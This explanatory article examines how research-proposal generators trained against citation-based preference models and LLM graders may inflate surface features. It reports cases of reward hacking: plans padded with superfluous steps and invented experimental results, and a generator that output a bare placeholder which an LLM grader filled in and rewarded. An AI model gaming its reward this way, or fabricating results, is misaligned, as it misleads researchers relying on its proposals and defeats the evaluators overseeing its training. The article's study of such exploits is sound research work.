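# Predicted stylistic exploits of research-proposal generators trained against preference models

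## How is a research-proposal generator trained against a preference model?

A research-proposal generator is a language model trained to write up research that nobody has done yet, whether as a short idea, a plan, or the title and abstract of a future paper. Training one is harder than training a model to write code, because tests can check code, but a proposal's worth becomes clear only after somebody has spent months carrying it out, if it ever does. Developers therefore borrow a method from chatbot training. They collect choices between pairs of texts, made by individual people, by experts or by a whole research community, and train a second language model, called the preference model, to predict those choices. They then reward the generator, called the policy in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), when the preference model predicts that its text would win.

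The preference model is given only text. Preferred papers differ from the rest both in the quality of their ideas and in how they read, and nothing in the training forces the model to separate them. A generator trained against this model could therefore learn to improve its research or only its prose. Five properties of the prose might become exaggerated: mathematical formalism, citation density, ambitious scope, fashionable terminology and confident claims of novelty. Whether this happens depends largely on the details of the training loop.

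### From citations to a judge

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model called Scientific Judge, then used it to train a proposal generator called Scientific Thinker.

The preference dataset draws on 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv through 2024. It pairs papers from the same subfield and roughly the same time, and labels the more cited paper in each pair as preferred. It includes only pairs whose citation counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Of the 720,341 pairs, 83% come from physics and about a tenth from computer science.

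Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The version most relevant here was trained from Qwen3-4B, an off-the-shelf model with four billion parameters. Training raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 77.3% on 1,000 test pairs with wider citation gaps than the training pairs. The model is shown each pair in both orders and must be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. A 30-billion-parameter version reached 82.7%.

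The 77.3% figure is for the checkpoint released as OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605*. The project page of Tong and colleagues lists 75.3% for the 4B judge, from an earlier and smaller test, alongside identical results for the generator against outside models. The generator may therefore have learned from a slightly older judge, but the difference doesn't affect anything below.

### From a judge to a generator

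Each training step begins with a seed paper, one of 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. The prompt asks for a follow-up idea "with high academic value and potential impact", and the generator answers with a title and an abstract. It does so eight times. The judge then compares every idea with every other, 28 matches in all, and the reward for an idea is the share of its matches that it wins:

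r_i = (1/(G − 1)) × Σ_{j ≠ i} s(o_i, o_j)

G is the number of ideas in the group (eight), o_i is the i-th idea, and s(o_i, o_j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 if it loses. An idea that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

Group-relative training (the full name of the algorithm is group relative policy optimization, GRPO) turns these rewards into updates by comparing each idea with its siblings. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

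A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The update changes the generator's weights so that, for similar prompts, the words of that idea become more probable if A_i, the "advantage", is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap limits how much each update can change these probabilities. Training then moves on to another seed paper.

Because every match has exactly one winner, the average reward in a group is always one half, however much better or worse the ideas become. A developer therefore can't use the average to track quality. The reward only ranks the eight ideas in a group against each other. Training reinforces any trait that some of the ideas have and others lack, if the judge favours it even slightly. This effect fades only when all eight have the trait to the same degree.

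The KL penalty limits this process by penalizing the generator more as it moves further from the distribution of texts it started with. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(o) − log π_ref(o) over texts o written by the current generator, where π(o) and π_ref(o) are the probabilities of o under the current generator and the reference model. Tong and colleagues multiplied this divergence by 0.001 for the generator and 0.03 for the judge.

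A weight of 0.001 makes the divergence penalty weak. Suppose the original model opens a quarter of its abstracts with some grand phrase, and training makes the phrase universal while changing nothing else. The divergence is then log 4, about 1.4, and the weighted penalty is about 0.0014. By comparison, the best of eight cleanly ranked ideas has an advantage of about 1.5. The penalty also doesn't distinguish style from substance, since it measures only how improbable the new texts would have been under the original model. Exaggerating a habit the model already partly has therefore incurs little penalty.

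### What the win rates measure

Tong and colleagues had each trained generator and its untrained starting model write an idea for the same 200 seed papers. Three larger language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on which idea was better. The 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of these comparisons and the 4-billion-parameter one won 76.5%. On another 200 seed papers from August to December 2025, after the training period, the rates were 83.0% and 76.0%.

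No expert decided any of these comparisons, and nobody carried out the proposed studies, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The three voters are held-out judges because they never supplied the training reward, but they answered the same question, word for word, as the reward model did during training: which of the two papers has the higher citation count, supposing both appeared at the same time? In defence of the vote, Tong and colleagues report that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That accuracy is respectable for real abstracts with large citation gaps, but it is weaker evidence that the vote can judge two machine-written abstracts on the same seed paper, which will never have citations to check the result against.

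The case studies illustrate what the voters respond to. One seed paper argued that a popular kind of reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already knows. The trained generator proposed using the model's own uncertainty to steer exploration, and named the method UG-VR. The published summary of Gemini 3 Pro's verdict describes this as a "more elegant, better-branded, and arguably more fundamental solution" than the untrained model's idea. GPT-5.2's reason was more substantial. It favored the method because it looked easier to adopt than the untrained model's proposed change to pre-training. The reasons therefore include both branding and content, which a win rate combines into one number.

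Tong and colleagues also repeated the generator's training with rewards from the plain Qwen3-4B model, which had not yet been trained on citations. The larger generator beat its starting model in 73.0% of comparisons, against 81.5% with the trained judge. On the later seed papers, the figures were 70.5% and 83.0%. Each figure comes from 200 comparisons, so the first gap is only just distinguishable from chance, while the second is clearer. Citation labels probably add something, but most of the advantage over the starting model was available without them.

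Proposals trained to score well with one small model also scored well with three large models from other developers, so the four evidently share some standard. That standard might be sound, since even the untrained 4B model scored 58.1% on the citation test, well above the 50% expected by chance, and many noisy but informative comparisons can add up to a useful reward. It might also largely favor polished, sweeping, well-named abstracts. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every evaluator in it is a language model reading unaltered text, so the 73.0% figure does not measure how much of the improvement is due to style.

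*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trains generators to suit individual researchers, suggests that language models agree with one another more than with people. Preference models trained on one language model's ratings ordered pairs of ideas the same way as another language model 76% to 91% of the time, but the same way as two PhD researchers only 46% to 67% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the language models scored a list of criteria, while the humans gave one overall rating. The result also doesn't show that the models agree about style. Still, it makes a panel of language models a weak check on a generator trained by another language model.

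### The controls, and the missing one

A judge could predict citations by recognising famous groups or hot subfields, without learning anything about ideas. To test for this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers belong to the same computer science professor, subfield and quarter of a year, so that neither reputation nor institution separates them. They also built 245 pairs with closely similar topics, as measured by embeddings (numerical representations that lie close together when texts are about similar things). On both sets, training raised the accuracy of the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. Reputation and broad topic therefore cannot fully explain the judges' accuracy, although they do play a part. In one printed example, the 30-billion-parameter judge correctly picks Google's Gemini 2.5 report over a lesser-known paper, and its stated reasons include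 "brand power".

The appendices describe no such control for writing style, such as matching the pairs on length, amount of mathematics or strength of claims, or restating the abstracts in uniform wording before the judge reads them. Pairing papers by professor may hold some writing habits constant, but the first author, who often does the writing, can change from paper to paper. More importantly for the generator, both controls test the judge only on papers that people wrote, so they cannot show how it ranks texts that training has pushed beyond the levels of formalism and hype that people use.

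### Other labels, and graders without labels

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, use journal tier instead of citations as the preference label. They object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on venue prestige and author networks, and are not available when a reviewer decides whether an idea is worth pursuing. Their models read a short research pitch and predict which of four tiers of journal published the work. The best accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% (public administration) to 85.5% (psychology), where chance is 25%. A fixed procedure had reduced each article to its research question and theoretical framing, which must also have removed much of the original style. Gong and colleagues trained only evaluators, so it is unknown how a generator trained against them would behave.

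Peer reviewers' scores could also serve as labels. Tong and colleagues used them only for testing, where the 4B judge picked the better-rated paper in 79.4% of pairs of submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. These pairs were easy because they were drawn from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. A single researcher can also supply all the labels. Each of the two PhD researchers in the study by Gu and colleagues rated 2,000 ideas, while *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) uses only 25 pairs from each of seven researchers. The choice of label matters for style because a preference model can learn only the stylistic habits that correlate with winning under that label. For example, fashionable vocabulary may well correlate with citations but hardly at all with one researcher's ratings.

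A developer can instead use a grader, a language model prompted to score proposals without any training on preference data, such as the plain Qwen3-4B model in the experiment above. The prompt often includes a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as feasibility or fit with the stated goal, and some groups have trained generators of research ideas and plans on rubric scores. A rubric specifies what should count, whereas a preference model learns whatever distinguished winners from losers in its data. But the grader still has to decide from the text alone whether a proposal meets each criterion, and a confident sentence may be enough for it to mark a criterion as met.

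### Reward hacking and surface features

Doing well on the reward while doing worse on what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns from the available measure, and J_true(π) for what it would earn from the true one. The pair of measures is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

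J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

Switching from π′ to π looks like an improvement but makes the results worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, this can be ruled out for two measures only if one of them is constant. Hacking is therefore almost always possible in principle, so we learn little about a particular system from knowing that it is hackable. The practical question is whether training reaches a policy like π, given its starting point and KL penalty.

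*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where a system exploits bugs in its environment. A generator that only writes abstracts has little environment to exploit, so the concern here is a flawed reward. In Tong and colleagues' training loop, the reward can fail at two points, because the judge's verdict is a proxy for citations and citations are a proxy for the value of the research. An abstract could mislead the judge about how often people would cite the paper, or the judge could correctly predict many citations for a paper that is popular but shallow.

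A surface feature is a property of a proposal's wording or form that can change while the proposed research stays the same. Clear examples are renaming a method and writing a plain averaging step as an equation. Ambition and fashion are harder to classify. Promising results "across all scientific domains" while planning a single experiment changes only the wording, but planning experiments in five domains changes the research. The setup also limits which features can grow. Scientific Thinker writes titles and abstracts, which rarely include references, so citation density could hardly increase there, though the other four features could.

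## What have trained proposal generators exploited so far?

At least two groups have described how a proposal generator went wrong during training. Both rewarded the generator with prompted graders rather than a preference model in the strict sense. One group's graders checked plans against a rubric, and the other's checked ideas against the abstract of a published paper. Both groups also switched off the KL penalty in their main runs. Their results show what this kind of training can do to proposals, but they are only indirect evidence about a preference model trained on citations.

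### Length, then detail

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen-3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to write plans for research goals. A language model read thousands of published papers and extracted from each one a goal and a rubric of ten items that a good plan should satisfy. The generator received only the goal. The grader, a frozen copy of the untrained generator, also received the rubric and a reference solution. For each item, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated. The guidelines asked, for example, for specific detail, a justified rationale and no unnecessary cost. An item counted as satisfied only if this list was empty, and the reward was

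reward = (satisfied items / all items) − format penalty

The format penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required markers, and 0 otherwise.

In early experiments by Goel and colleagues, the generator learned to exploit length by writing much longer plans. They give two reasons: a longer plan is more likely to touch on any given rubric item, and language models used as judges tend to favour longer texts. In response, they set a word limit on the plan but let the generator reason at any length beforehand.

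The cap stopped the plans from getting longer, but the generator still had to satisfy ten items it couldn't see, so it still had an incentive to mention as many plausible components as would fit. The grader's scores kept rising over the training run. Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model that supplied none of the reward, scored the same plans with the same rubrics, and its scores began to diverge from the grader's after about step 120. Its scores for specific detail stopped keeping pace after about step 140. On cost and effort efficiency, the grader's scores rose while Claude-4-Sonnet's fell.

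Goel and colleagues published plans that their model wrote for one goal at several points in training. They report that the plans from steps 180 and 260 contain superfluous details, including numerical results of experiments the model could not have run. They suggest that the grader may have scored these inventions as specificity. They used the checkpoint from step 100 as their main model.

The exact turning point is uncertain because Claude-4-Sonnet is a weak stand-in for a human expert here. When Goel and colleagues later asked experts which of two plans was better overall, Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the expert majority 50.0% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5-Thinking. It also marked as satisfied only about a third of the rubric items that experts considered satisfied. The invented results are stronger evidence of overoptimization because a reader can recognise them as false without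 trusting any judge.

A smaller experiment gives little support for a KL penalty as a remedy. Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter generator with and without the penalty, using the same weight as Tong and colleagues, 0.001. Claude-4-Sonnet judged 29.7% of rubric items satisfied without the penalty and 23.3% with it. For some guidelines, including specific detail, scores clearly worsened with further training only when the penalty was present. Goel and colleagues noticed no reward hacking when they inspected the plans from the run without the penalty, but that run lasted 200 steps, and a longer one might have turned out differently.

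Another of their experiments suggests that imitating a style is not enough to satisfy a rubric. They fine-tuned the small model to reproduce the reference solutions, without any reward. It copied their style, down to the same first word, but began to miss requirements stated outright in the goal. The share of items that Claude-4-Sonnet judged satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. A strong model applying a rubric can therefore penalise empty imitation. The weaker grader failed to penalise extra material that looked like an answer to the rubric.

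### Experts preferred the plans but found them less feasible

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the step-100 model with plans from the untrained one across 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each goal and had 45 minutes per assessment. During a pilot, the researchers caught an annotator using a language model. They then had the annotation service enforce a ban on language models and hid instructions in the task document to expose anyone who pasted it into one.

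| Criterion | Share of comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Predicted outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts rated the trained model's plans 7.89 out of 10 on average and the untrained model's 7.31. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. Training clearly produced plans that experts would rather give to a graduate student, so the gain was not entirely an exploit.

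The same experts found the plans harder to carry out. With about 300 judgments, the clarity result is barely distinguishable from an even split, but the feasibility result is well below an even split. The guidelines defined feasibility as fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity, so a low feasibility score reflects a problem similar to the superfluous detail that appeared later in training. Some of this growth in complexity had therefore happened by step 100, before the two models' scores diverged.

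Goel and colleagues blame the grader's poor judgment of cost. The rubric probably contributed too. Three language models compared a small generator trained with both the goal-specific rubrics and the general guidelines against one trained with the guidelines alone. The first generator won 63.4% of cases overall, but only 16.2% on feasibility. A generator satisfies each goal-specific item by adding something to the proposal, and only the cost guideline gives it a reason to leave anything out.

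The experts, like the graders, saw only the text, and nobody carried out the plans to check them. Some experts may have favored thorough-looking plans for the same reasons the grader did. They also never compared the step-100 plans with later ones, so there is no human measurement of how much the plans worsened over the extra 80 or 160 steps of training. Outside machine learning, the only evidence comes from language models, whose judgments differ. In comparisons of whole plans for medical research goals, Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the trained model's plan 69.1% of the time and Claude-4-Sonnet only 28.5%.

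### Ideas that weren't there

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward harder to exploit by grading each proposal against a published method. They took papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, and reduced each one to a research question that did not reveal its solution. The generator, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, proposed a method to answer the question. The grader compared the proposal with the paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise. Salimi and colleagues reasoned that language models are better at detecting similarity than at judging novelty.

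The generator exploited this reward too. Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompting strategies for the grader and read the generator's output during training. Some ideas became excessively long, others became very specific but irrelevant to the question, and others stayed so vague that they could match almost anything. Either vagueness or irrelevant detail could earn a reward from a grader that checks for resemblance. Salimi and colleagues do not report how often each fault occurred.

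In the most striking exploit, the generator learned to answer with a placeholder such as "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. The grader was a language model whose prompt included the research question and the real abstract, and it wrote out its reasoning before deciding. When it received a placeholder, it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this idea matched the abstract, and awarded a 1.

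The average reward stayed near zero for roughly the first six epochs (passes through the training questions), then rose sharply and settled near 1 by epoch 11. This pattern makes sense under group-relative training. If all eight ideas for a question earn 0, none is better than average and the generator learns nothing from that question. Once one placeholder earns 1 while the other seven ideas earn 0, training makes placeholders more likely, so later groups contain more of them. The placeholder phrase looks like the blank in a formatting template, so a model could easily reproduce it by accident the first time.

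Salimi and colleagues discovered the exploit by reading samples that had received full reward, and they changed the grader to stop it.

### What perfect precision leaves open

To choose among grader designs, Salimi and colleagues assembled 177 examples from several training runs, including known cases of reward hacking. Each example consisted of a research question, an abstract and a generated idea. Seven experts decided by majority vote whether the idea deserved a reward. The researchers focused on precision, the share of ideas rewarded by the grader that the experts also rewarded, because wrongly rewarding an idea trains the generator to exploit the grader.

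A single call to the grader reached a precision of 0.85, and a version of the debate with only one analyst reached 0.906. The final design used three copies of a 120-billion-parameter model, two as analysts that debate the match and one as an evaluator that decides. Its precision was 1.00 in all five test runs. Salimi and colleagues call it a "foolproof gatekeeper", but a test of this size can't establish that.

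The final grader was also very reluctant to give rewards. Its recall was 0.30, meaning that it accepted only 30% of the ideas that the experts approved. Its overall accuracy was 0.78, and from these figures we can work out how many acceptances the perfect score rests on. If P is the number of good ideas in the set, and the grader's only errors are the 70% of them that it misses, then

0.70 × P = 0.22 × 177, so P ≈ 56

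and the grader accepted about 0.30 × 56, or 17, ideas per run. A grader that was wrong in one acceptance out of ten would still get 17 in a row right about one time in six. Repeating the test five times on the same examples shows that the grader is consistent, but it adds no new examples.

The researchers also used these 177 examples to choose the winning design from dozens of prompts and architectures, so its score is somewhat inflated. The results for other numbers of analysts suggest this kind of noise. Precision was 1.00 with two, four or six analysts but 0.962 with three, and there is no obvious reason why adding a third analyst would make the grader less precise and adding a fourth would reverse that.

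A larger test set would solve these statistical problems, but it would still consist of ideas that earlier generators had produced. Further training makes whatever the current grader rewards more common. Even the smaller training set of 320 questions gives a generator 38,400 attempts, at eight ideas per question over 15 epochs. If the generator even occasionally produces a type of answer that the grader wrongly rewards, training will tend to amplify it, however rare it was in the test set. For example, a test set assembled before anyone had seen a placeholder would not have revealed that exploit.

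The grader also had low recall, rejecting most of the good ideas, and this could allow an exploit that precision cannot measure. If the good ideas it accepted tended to be worded like the target abstract, training would favour that wording even if every rewarded idea was good. Salimi and colleagues did not test for this, but they acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals that resemble well-known work.

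They also had experts rate ideas for 30 unsolved research questions from PhD candidates, on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained generator scored higher than the untrained one on novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93) and slightly lower on feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). But it had the advantage of writing ten ideas per question and submitting the one it rated most novel, which the untrained generator did not do. A language model that scored single ideas without this selection also rated the trained generator's ideas more novel and less feasible on all three sets of questions it graded. The differences in feasibility are modest but in the same direction as in the expert study by Goel and colleagues.

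### Looking for the five features in published outputs

Neither group counted equations, citations, fashionable terms or claims of novelty before and after training. They did publish a few outputs, which readers can check for the five features. Because the examples are few and the developers chose them, they can illustrate a habit but not show how common it is.

The fullest comparison from Goel and colleagues is between two plans for a system that keeps the documentation of software tools accurate for the language models that use them. The untrained model's plan logs how models use each tool, looks for mismatches with the documentation and has a model rewrite the faulty sections. The trained model's plan keeps this loop and adds a simulated user that tries out the tools. This is a real improvement because the rubric included trial and error, which the untrained model's plan lacked. The trained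 model's plan also adds live tests of each revision, a knowledge graph linking the tools and a separate software container for every tool.

**Ambitious scope** is the feature with the most support. The additions make the project larger, and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which otherwise rated the trained plan higher, called the architecture "far from cost-efficient for a research context". Together with the experts' verdict on feasibility, this suggests that training can increase the amount of work a plan proposes. It is less clear that training also inflates the promised results, because the untrained plan already promised a fully automated system for hundreds of tools.

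**Mathematical formalism** in the form of equations is absent from this trained plan and from the three trained ideas printed by Salimi and colleagues. The plan does add precise numbers. It accepts a revision only with more than "0.85 confidence" and a 10% improvement, and adopts it only if success rises by more than 5%. It doesn't define the confidence score or justify the thresholds. The untrained plan's rules for accepting a revision contain no numbers. These thresholds and the invented results from later in training could be related to decorative mathematics, since they also make a text look exact with little effort.

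The evidence on **fashionable terminology** is mixed. The trained documentation plan is full of current engineering vocabulary, but so are plans for the same goal from larger models without this training. Grok-4 even chose the same name for its system, DocRefine. One question in the study by Salimi and colleagues asked how to protect speech-recognition models from attacks. The untrained model's idea relied on "online learning and transfer learning", and the trained model's on "meta-learning" and "differentiable neural processes", with little explanation of how these would recognise an attack. For a question about updating user profiles, however, the trained model proposed LSTM networks, which were long out of fashion by then. Both models suggested updating a profile when behaviour shifts, but the trained model added more components and an evaluation.

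**Citation density** could hardly have grown in either project, because neither asked for a bibliography. None of these trained outputs cites a paper. The only references in the samples from Salimi and colleagues come from ResearchAgent, a prompted baseline that draws on related papers when it writes.

**Confident novelty claims** are also absent from these trained outputs. Two prompted baselines, GPT Researcher and AI Scientist-v2, called their ideas "novel" in several of the same samples, so the habit exists without this training. Its absence here is weak evidence about how generators would behave under other rewards. Goel and colleagues used guidelines that do not mention novelty, and Salimi and colleagues used a grader that looked for a match with an existing abstract, so claiming novelty would not have raised either reward. A preference model trained on citations might well reward such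 claims.

Tong and colleagues trained a proposal generator against a preference model. In an excerpt from its reasoning, the generator brainstorms titles and lists what the abstract must include before it writes. The resulting title, "Beyond the Leash: Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Verifiable Reward Learning", plays on the seed paper's title, "The Invisible Leash". The generator evidently considers presentation separately, but the excerpt cannot show whether training introduced this.

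### An exploit outside the list

All five features describe readable proposals. A placeholder has none of them, since it contains no equations, citations, fashionable terms or promises. A developer who watched only for increases in these features would have seen them all fall to zero as the reward approached its maximum, and might have concluded that training had removed the hype from the generator's proposals.

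The exploit depended on the grader having the answer in its prompt and writing freely before giving its verdict. This exploit would not work on a preference model that compares two abstracts, because the model has no target abstract to copy from. But Scientific Judge, the preference model of Tong and colleagues, also writes out its reasoning before choosing, and it could conceivably fill the gaps in a vague proposal with better ideas of its own.

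Exploitation might also be harder to notice in Tong and colleagues' tournament. A reward that jumps from near 0 to near 1 looks suspicious, but the tournament's average reward never changes. A developer would have to read the winning ideas, which is how Salimi and colleagues found the placeholders.

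## How can one predict which surface features training will inflate?

A developer can predict some of a generator's future habits from the preference model, the generator's current habits and the output format. A surface feature should increase with training if the preference model rewards it, the generator's outputs already vary in how much of it they contain, the generator can easily add more of it, and nothing in the evaluation penalises it.

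### Four conditions

For training to inflate a surface feature, the preference model must favour that feature when the proposed research stays the same. You can't tell whether it does from its test accuracy. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two preference models, based on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, to the same accuracy of 79.8%. Neither could check facts, but the Qwen-based model favoured confident specifics, while the Llama-based model favoured signs of diligence. They used each to train two small chatbots, then asked the chatbots about some 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. Before this training, the chatbots invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. Training against the Qwen-based model raised this to 97% and 100%, and training against the Llama-based model cut it to 17% and 30%. The chatbots trained against the Llama-based model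 had learned to deflect instead, and they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

In the same experiment, both preference models gave chatbots' answers about the same score whether or not the answers adopted a user's wrong suggestion. The rate of this fault, called sycophancy, stayed within nine percentage points of its starting level in every pairing. So a fault can persist without growing when the preference model neither rewards nor penalizes it.

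The generator's outputs must also vary in the feature, because group-relative training uses only differences within a group. The initial variation can be tiny, as with the placeholder that Salimi and colleagues found, so tests on the untrained generator can miss a feature that training later makes common. Wang and colleagues compared training with best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the highest-scoring one. They called a reward gain unearned if two larger "gold" models, which stood in for true quality, did not confirm it. For the Qwen chatbot and the Qwen-based preference model, formatting such as bullet points accounted for 35% of the unearned gain after 600 training steps, but none of it under best-of-n selection.

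Adding the feature must be easy compared with improving the research. Renaming a method takes a few words, while designing a better experiment may be beyond the generator's ability. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the unearned share of the reward gain was 41% and 43% for the Qwen chatbots but 61% and 66% for the Llama chatbots. They attribute the difference to the Llama chatbots' weaker starting point, which left less real quality for training to gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate preference model, and found that smaller models exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger models did.

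Finally, training will inflate a feature only if no penalty is large enough to cancel the reward for it. A penalty inside the training reward, like the word limit that Goel and colleagues imposed, acts on the generator directly. An evaluation outside the training loop does not, but a developer can use it to decide when to stop training.

These conditions apply only to features that somebody has thought to check. Wang and colleagues wrote rules that strip eight surface habits from a text, including formatting, disclaimers and lists of resources. These eight habits explained only 6% to 30% of the unearned gain, and adding length raised the total to at most half. Correct predictions for all five features in a proposal could therefore miss most of what training exploits.

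### How a tournament turns ties into style rewards

Suppose a generator writes four equally good ideas, and the judge consistently prefers the more polished one in each pair. In a round-robin, where the reward is the share of matches won, the ideas earn 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average is 1/2 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the advantages are

(1 − 0.5)/0.37 ≈ +1.34, then +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

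The update is as large as if the four ideas had ranged from brilliant to worthless, but it depends only on their differences in style. A grader that scored each idea against a rubric and gave all four 7 out of 10 would have produced no update.

The tournament discards the margin of each win, but restoring the margins wouldn't solve the problem, because group-relative training magnifies small differences whenever a group has no large ones. If a preference model gave the four ideas separate scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, dividing by the standard deviation would produce exactly the same four advantages as the tournament.

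In real groups, ideas also differ in quality. If one of the four ideas is clearly best and the other three are equally good, quality determines which idea ranks first and style determines the order of the other three. The rewards are still 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, but style now accounts for 40% of their variance. Tong and colleagues sample all eight ideas in a group from one model and one seed paper, so near-ties in quality may be common in their training.

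A judge that chose at random between equally good ideas would also produce large advantages, but these would favour different features in different groups and roughly cancel over thousands of seed papers. The advantages from a consistent preference add up, even if the preference is slight.

### How far a feature moves

A simple model gives the size of the change. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting generator, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The best generator under this objective reweights each text y exponentially by its reward r(y), a standard result that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also use:

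π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting generator and π* the optimal one. Let x be the amount of some feature in a text. Suppose x is normally distributed in the starting generator, with mean m and variance s², and each extra unit earns w in reward. After reweighting, the density of x is proportional to

exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²) + wx/β)

Completing the square turns this into a constant times

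exp(−(x − m − ws²/β)²/(2s²))

This is a normal distribution with the same variance as before, and its mean has moved by

shift = w s² / β

Measured in standard deviations, the shift is ws/β, the reward for one standard deviation of the feature divided by the strength of the penalty.

Suppose proposals cite 10 works on average with a standard deviation of 4, each extra citation adds 0.05 to the reward, and β is 0.1. Training then raises the mean by 0.05 × 16 / 0.1 = 8, or two standard deviations, to 18 works. Suppose also that research quality varies independently of citations and adds 0.1 to the reward per standard deviation. Quality then improves by one standard deviation, which raises the average reward by 0.1, while the extra citations raise it by 0.4. Citations contribute four times as much as quality, even though their reward per standard deviation is only twice as large, because each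 feature contributes (ws)²/β, where ws is its reward per standard deviation.

Changing β doesn't alter this balance. Doubling the penalty halves both shifts, so citations still move twice as far as quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that a KL penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but doesn't fix the reward.

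The formula is better at ranking features than at predicting how far each will shift. With the penalty of 0.001 that Tong and colleagues used, the shift in the same example would be 200 standard deviations, and with no penalty the shift would have no limit. Real training stops long before reaching the optimum that the formula describes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that a stronger KL penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping earlier, so a large β can loosely represent a short training run.

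### Where the formula fails

The prediction depends on the assumption that citation counts are normally distributed. Actual counts cannot fall below zero, and a few proposals may cite far more than the rest. If the counts followed an exponential distribution with the same mean of 10, each extra citation would make a proposal rarer by a factor of exp(−0.1), while the reweighting would favour it by a factor of exp(0.5). There would then be no finite optimum, and citations would grow until something outside the formula stopped them.

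For features that are either present or absent, reweighting multiplies the odds that they appear. If the word "novel" appears in 10% of abstracts and adds 0.2 to the reward, with β still at 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and it ends up in 45% of abstracts. With the same reward, a phrase that starts in 0.1% of abstracts reaches only about 0.7%. Rare features therefore need a larger reward or longer training to become common.

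The reward is unlikely to be linear either. A preference model may favour 18 citations over 10 and still reject a proposal with 200, and a win rate can't exceed 1. Its preferences can also change as the generator's texts change. On the Qwen chatbot's answers from before training, the Llama-based preference model of Wang and colleagues showed no preference between invented details and admitted uncertainty. On the answers from after training, it clearly preferred deflections to invented details. A developer who measured the preference only at the start would not have predicted how much less the chatbot would invent.

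Features may also be correlated. If better proposals from the starting generator tend to cite more, rewarding citations improves quality too. With a correlation of 0.5 in the example above, the citation reward alone would raise quality by one standard deviation. Training can likewise inflate an unrewarded feature, such as length, if it is correlated with a rewarded one.

For small shifts, a more general rule avoids most of these problems. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the average of any feature moves by approximately its covariance with the reward, divided by β. A developer can therefore sample proposals from the untrained generator, score them with the preference model, and see which features go with high scores. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses the same exponential reweighting to estimate in advance, from repeated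 human ratings, how much people will gain from a small amount of optimization. A positive covariance predicts that a feature will grow, but it doesn't show that the preference model favours the feature itself, since the feature may only be correlated with better research.

### The output format can reverse the direction

The predicted increase in a feature is proportional to its variance, so a feature can't grow in a format that leaves no room for it. Suppose references are so rare in abstracts that the standard deviation of their number is 0.3 instead of 4. With the same reward and penalty as before, the average rises by 0.045 references instead of 8. Equations are nearly as rare in abstracts, so a generator that writes abstracts, like that of Tong and colleagues, would have to show formalism mainly through technical wording. The same preference model could have much larger effects on a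 generator that writes full proposals with a methods section and a bibliography.

The format and the reward together can also shorten a text. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write biology abstracts that imitate a private collection without exposing it. The model received eight required properties for each abstract, such as the research area, the organism and the type of data. A grader then read the abstract, and the reward was the share of those properties that the grader identified correctly.

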